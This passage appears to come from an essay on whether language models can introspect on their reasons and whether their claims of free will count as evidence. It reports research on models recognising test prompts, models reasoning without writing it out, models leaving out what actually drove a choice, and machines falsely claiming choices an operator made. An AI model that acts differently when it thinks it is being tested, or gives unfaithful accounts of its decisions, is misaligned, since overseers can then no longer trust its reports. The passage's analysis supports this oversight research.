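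Similarly, the description "the model believes this is a test" might refer to a state that only registers that a prompt looks artificial. Among other checks of this description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic and found that signs of the belief became weaker. Šekrst and Geld reply that the signs would also have weakened if the state only registered that a prompt looked artificial. The difference could matter in practice. If a real customer sent an oddly formatted request, we would want to know whether the model was likely to treat it as a test.

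Readable English doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are accurate either. Before the main training, the first copy learns to imitate Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty then discourages it from drifting from that style. So the descriptions would sound like sensible summaries even if some were wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

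Researchers can test a description of a model's activations by changing it. When Claude was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced this with "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a result ties the state to what the model does, but say it leaves open whether the state is a belief, an instruction or just a tendency to produce certain words. This is a fair point, but the experiment still shows a good deal about what the line depended on.

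Other tools support more modest claims. One, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a model's activations would affect what it goes on to write, and uses this to list the concepts the model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that better reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The list doesn't show how the concepts are related, so it can't be wrong about that, but researchers still have to work out whether a listed concept influenced the decision.

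In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that inspect activations directly. His team at Anthropic also helps investigate cases in which models have misbehaved, and the conclusion often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

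### From states to reasons

To know why it made a decision, a model needs to know more than which states it was in. Suppose it is choosing between two washing machines for Gregor Samsa, who dislikes noise and high prices. In Atkinson's experiment, the value of an option depends on each feature's weight and on where the option falls in that feature's range, with 0 for the lowest possible figure and 1 for the highest:

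value = Σᵢ weightᵢ × (figureᵢ − lowestᵢ) / (highestᵢ − lowestᵢ)

Imagine that the two machines differ only as follows:

| Feature | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −80 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 points in favour of B |
| Price | −40 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 28 points in favour of A |

The model chooses A, which scores 20 points higher. Noise matters most to Gregor, but it doesn't explain this choice, because A is the noisier machine and the model chose it for its price. Plunkett and Atkinson tested whether models could report what matters most in general, not why they made a particular choice. Their models could have known Gregor's general preferences and still misunderstood this choice, just as people who know their own tastes well can misunderstand why they chose something.

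The experiments with injected concepts examine particular moments, but not decisions. When a model reports an injected thought about the sea, the report doesn't show whether that thought affected any later choice. A better test would inject two concepts, only one of which changed the model's choice, and ask the model to explain that choice. If it named only the concept responsible, it would show some knowledge of its reasons. The experiment with the mistaken expert is a reason for caution, because the expert's choice was easy to read in the models' activations, but the models hardly ever mentioned it.

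The rigged tool case comes closer, since the translated activations showed where one particular answer came from and a second method confirmed it. But the researchers discovered this, not the model. The copy that wrote the description began as the same model, but that does not make the description introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a model is naturally better than other models at interpreting its own activations because it already works with the same internal code.

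A model might also infer its reasons. If it could report Gregor's weights accurately, it could compare the figures for the two machines and work out that price was the deciding factor. The answer would be correct as long as the reported weights were the ones that had produced the choice. The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found is some evidence that, in their best models, the reported weights did produce the choices.

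## If a machine says it chose freely, is that evidence that it did?

After choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, a language model might say that it could have picked the other one and that the choice was its own. People say the same about themselves with great confidence, and that confidence is one of the main reasons for believing in free will. In the eighteenth century, Samuel Johnson remarked that all theory was against the freedom of the will and all experience was for it. But several computer scientists have tried to explain why a fully determined machine might also describe itself this way.

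### Seeing only part of a decision

McCarthy thought a system could truthfully report having choices because it can inspect one stage of its own decision, the list of available actions. If asked what it is doing, it can answer that it has these options and intends to find out which leads to the best result. He held that the human sensation of free will consists of reports like this, whether spoken or only thought. He thought the chess programs of his day had free will in his simple sense but were not conscious of having it.

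Suppose a chess program has a reporting routine that can read the list of moves but not the code that scores them. Halfway through the search, the routine prints "I can castle or take the bishop". This is true in McCarthy's sense, and it comes from the list the program is using. The routine would be wrong only if it added that nothing determines which move the program will make. The list omits whatever determines the move, but that doesn't show that nothing does.

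In 1965, the American AI researcher Marvin Minsky offered a less flattering explanation in *Matter, Mind and Models*. People can say whether they would fit through a gap in a fence without trying it, because they have a model of their own body. Minsky thought they answer questions about their minds from a simplified model of themselves, too. On his account, they recognise rules in only some parts of this model. They dislike explaining the rest with more rules, because then something else seems to be in control, and chance seems no better. So they add a third part, the will. They can say nothing definite about it, because whenever they notice a regularity in their behaviour, they move it to the part governed by rules.

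Minsky conjectured that our belief in free will begins in childhood, when we learn to resent being forced to do things, and that we later treat scientific laws as another kind of force. He expected intelligent machines to be as stubborn about free will as people are, and concluded that the strength of such a conviction is evidence only about the believer's model of itself.

The part about childhood gives us little reason to expect this of machines, since nobody has to build a machine that resents compulsion. Gaps in a machine's model of itself are more likely. Minsky pointed out that a program can in principle contain a complete description of itself, but no system can analyse every step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first. His conclusion also seems too strong. If a machine's model of itself records that it compared two moves, and would not record this otherwise, its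 report is evidence about the machine as well.

### Can a decider know its decision in advance?

We often don't know what we will decide until we have thought it through. Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that this is why we feel free, and that a deterministic machine would be in the same position. His proof adapts Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

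In one version of Lloyd's proof, a "decider" is a program that answers yes or no to numbered questions by a deadline, and silence counts as no. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Give every possible decider a number.
2. Suppose there is a predictor that can work out any decider's answer to any question, always within the deadline.
3. We can then build a contrary decider. Given question *k*, it uses the predictor to find out how decider *k* would answer question *k*, and gives the opposite answer.
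4. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrary decider also meets the deadline. It must therefore have a number of its own, say 7.
5. Ask decider 7 question 7. If the predictor's result is yes, decider 7 answers no, and if the result is no, it answers yes. The predictor is wrong either way.
6. So there is no such predictor.

A slower predictor could succeed by running the decider and waiting for its answer. Without a deadline, some deciders may never reach a decision, and no program can predict all deciders, however long it runs. Lloyd concludes that simulating your own decision process is less efficient than carrying it out.

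The proof shows that no general method is always fast enough, but it doesn't rule out a particular decider foreseeing a particular decision. A program that answers no to everything could easily predict its own answers. Other people may also predict decisions that we can't predict ourselves. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife knew all along that he would order the same plate of chile rellenos as always.

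Lloyd leaves open whether his results show that anyone is free. He says a compatibilist can take them to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take them to explain an illusion. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord criticized a similar theory on the grounds that a will can appear free without being free.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, use an example to argue that the speed of a prediction doesn't affect whether the predicted act is free. John, a cook, remembers his late Canadian wife one morning and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned John and his flat in perfect detail and locked the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which works out what he will cook. Our judgement about John's freedom should be the same whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

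Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. If it did, those thoughts were, in a good sense, the source of his choice. They conjecture, but have not proved, that for most computations any successful prediction has to include a nearly exact copy of the original process.

### Rightly believing in one's own free will

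In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), the computer scientists Blum and Blum accept that a determined machine lacks free will as people usually understand it, but argue that the machine can still "rightly" believe it has free will. Their example is a design called the Conscious Turing Machine, in which many processors compete to put a short message on a small central stage. The machine then broadcasts the winning message to all the processors. In this design, a conscious thought is a broadcast message.

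Suppose a machine playing chess broadcasts the question of which move to make, then possible moves and where they would lead. Blum and Blum call this sequence the feeling of free will, and call choosing the option that seems best the exercise of free will. If we ask the machine how it decided, it can describe what it broadcast, but it has no such access to the work its processors did without broadcasting, so it may have to answer "I don't know" about that work.

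They think the feeling comes from recognising that there are choices and that selecting one takes further thought. They reject Lloyd's explanation that it comes from being unable to predict the result. This seems right. Someone doing long division doesn't know the answer until they have worked it out, but they don't feel free to choose it.

It is less clear which of the machine's beliefs are true. Blum and Blum define free will itself as the ability to violate the laws of physics, and conclude that nothing has it. By that definition, the machine's belief in its free will is false. It can still rightly believe that it has options, can evaluate them, and that the decision comes from within it, which is close to what McCarthy meant by free will. Blum and Blum's definition also requires more than many libertarians do. If the laws of physics leave open whether Kane's businesswoman stops to help,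 she violates none of them either way.

Blum and Blum also describe how an operator could take control of the machine by installing a processor whose messages have infinite weight and so always win. In their example, the processor gives the machine a seizure whenever it tries to do something forbidden. A more discreet operator might use such a processor to select every chess move while the other processors went on broadcasting questions and suggestions. The machine might then claim to have chosen moves that the operator had selected.

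### Copying and prediction

Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, rejects introspective reports as evidence because we can't decide between people whose reports conflict. He asks instead how well an outsider could predict a system without destroying it. He uses "freedom" for a strong kind of unpredictability, in which nobody can reliably assign even probabilities to what the system will do. A radioactive atom isn't free in this sense, because physics gives the probability that it will decay. Aaronson is inclined to think that free will requires this unpredictability, though he doesn't think the two are the same.

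If acting freely means that no one could predict the choice or even calculate its probabilities, an ordinary computer doesn't act freely. An operator can copy the program and its data, run the copy and see what the original will do. If the program uses random numbers, the operator can still calculate the probabilities. A copy of a language model, given the same text and the same random numbers, will even produce the same claim to have chosen freely.

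Unlike a program, a human brain may be impossible to copy exactly. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, but he regards it as an open scientific question whether tiny details that nobody can measure grow into differences in what a person does. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that if the mind is mostly classical, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions despite the theorem. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson still ties whatever is special about people to the possibility that nobody can clone, predict or rewind their minds.

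Aaronson cares about this partly because he sees no practical difference between a perfect predictor of you and a second copy of you. If copying were possible, you could leave a backup at home before a dangerous climb, and it would be unclear whether deleting it after you got home safely was murder. Krumm and Müller also think a predictor would probably have to contain a version of the person, but they take this to support the idea that John is the source of his choice.

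Their conclusion seems more convincing, at least about control. If physicists proved tomorrow that a scanner could copy John, it's hard to see why he would have less control over what he eats for breakfast than he has today. Copying would still raise difficult questions about which of the two was John.

### Does freedom depend on who is watching?

On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, whether a machine is free depends partly on how people respond to it. She specifies the condition in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022): a computer has free will if, in the actual world, it appears to be the ultimate origin of its actions to average teachers who are training it to generalise from experience. Turing wanted these teachers to know little about the machine's inner workings, just as schoolteachers know little about their pupils' brains.

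On this view, a machine's claim to have chosen freely matters only if it affects how the machine appears to its teachers. Being determined would not make the machine's freedom a sham, just as a tomato is still red even though its atoms have no colour.

In *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), the philosopher Michael Wheeler criticises Proudfoot's parallel account of intelligence. Turing observed that people who understand how a machine works are less inclined to call it intelligent, and he kept experts out of his test. Wheeler objects that, on Proudfoot's account, an expert who denies that the machine is intelligent seems to be wrong merely for disagreeing with a novice, whatever the expert has found inside the machine.

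This objection seems even stronger when we apply it to free will. Suppose a hidden operator chooses everything a robot does, as in Wolf's example. The robot surprises its teacher with clever answers and tells her that it thought of them itself. To her, the robot appears to be the origin of what it does. Proudfoot could reply that these aren't normal conditions, because the teacher isn't really training the robot. But somebody has to look at how the robot works to find that out.

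Wheeler suggests that intelligence is more like water. People first identified water by how it looked and tasted, but whether something is water depends on what it is made of. If free will is similar, we can use a teacher's impression to reach a provisional verdict, and withdraw that verdict if we discover the operator.

### Reports that come from training

A language model could claim to be free without inspecting any part of its decision. Its training text must contain many sentences in which people say they chose something or could have done otherwise, and the model can produce similar sentences. The text must also contain many statements that computers only follow their programs, so the model can just as easily deny being free.

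Lloyd considered a simple version of this problem. He proposed a test with four questions that a system asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make decisions by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system that truthfully answers yes, yes, yes and no to Lloyd's four questions is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't simulate anything. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass if its programmers let it answer such questions. But he points out that someone could wire a very simple device to give the right four answers to any questions, and that we need not believe it. This doesn't trouble him, because the test is for the system's own benefit and cheats harm only themselves. But the possibility of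 cheating does matter to anyone else who wants to know whether to believe the system.

Suppose a company trains two copies of a model, rewarding one for saying "I chose freely" and the other for saying "I have no free will", while both still choose washing machines by the same process. Their reports contradict each other even though that process is the same, so neither report is evidence about it.

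A report isn't worthless just because the speaker learned the words from other people. Children learn from others to say "I did it on purpose" and "I slipped", and we can often rely on them because what they say depends on whether they jumped into a puddle or fell.

We can measure how much a report is worth by comparing how likely it is if the system chose freely with how likely it is if the system didn't:

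odds after the report = odds before × P(report if free) / P(report if not free)

Suppose we start out thinking a model is as likely to have chosen freely as not. If it claims to have chosen freely 95 percent of the time whether or not it did, the fraction is 95/95, or 1, and the claim shouldn't change our estimate. If it makes the claim after 80 percent of free choices and 20 percent of unfree ones, the fraction is 80/20, or 4, and the claim should raise our estimate that it chose freely from 50 to 80 percent.

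Training can therefore increase or destroy a report's value as evidence. If developers reward a model for claiming freedom regardless of how it made its choice, the fraction moves towards 1. But Plunkett and colleagues made their models' reports about preferences more accurate by training the models on accurate examples. Developers could perhaps do the same for reports about whether a model had compared several options. They would have to test the model on unfamiliar cases, because it might only have learned to say that it compared options whenever the question was long.

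### What the report would have to depend on

A report is evidence of freedom only if it depends on whatever freedom requires, and theories disagree about what that is.

| What freedom requires | What the report would have to depend on | Could the system detect this in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the results of different actions, as for McCarthy | Whether it made the comparison | Yes, in principle |
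| Control by its own beliefs and goals, as for List | Whether different goals would have changed the decision | Partly, if it can work out what it would have done |
| No bypassing of its judgement | Whether someone interfered | Only if the interference left a trace it could read |
| Strong unpredictability, as for Aaronson | Whether an outsider could predict it | Probably not by introspection |
| No determination by earlier causes | Whether earlier causes settled the decision | No |

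McCarthy's kind of freedom is the easiest to test. We could attach the same reporting module to his two programs for noughts and crosses, one of which compares moves while the other looks them up in a table. If the module prints "I considered several moves" for both, its report isn't evidence of freedom. If it prints this only for the program that compares moves, and stops printing it when we disable the comparison, the report is good evidence of freedom in McCarthy's sense.

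To test for interference, a researcher could alter a language model's activations to force a choice, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model whether the choice was its own. An answer of "yes" would resemble the explanations people in Lund gave for preferring a face they had rejected.

No similar test would work for the freedom that incompatibilists have in mind. Suppose we replace a language model's pseudo-random numbers with numbers from a Geiger counter. If the numbers happen to be the same, the model will write the same words, including "I could have done otherwise". Those words can't be evidence that its choice was undetermined, because it would also have written them with the pseudo-random numbers.

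The same problem may affect people's reports. A libertarian can reply that we should trust our experience of freedom until we have a reason to doubt it. McCarthy's and the Blums' explanations give us some reason to doubt it, because on both accounts a determined agent that compared its options would have much the same experience. They show that people would probably feel free even if they were determined, but not that people are determined.
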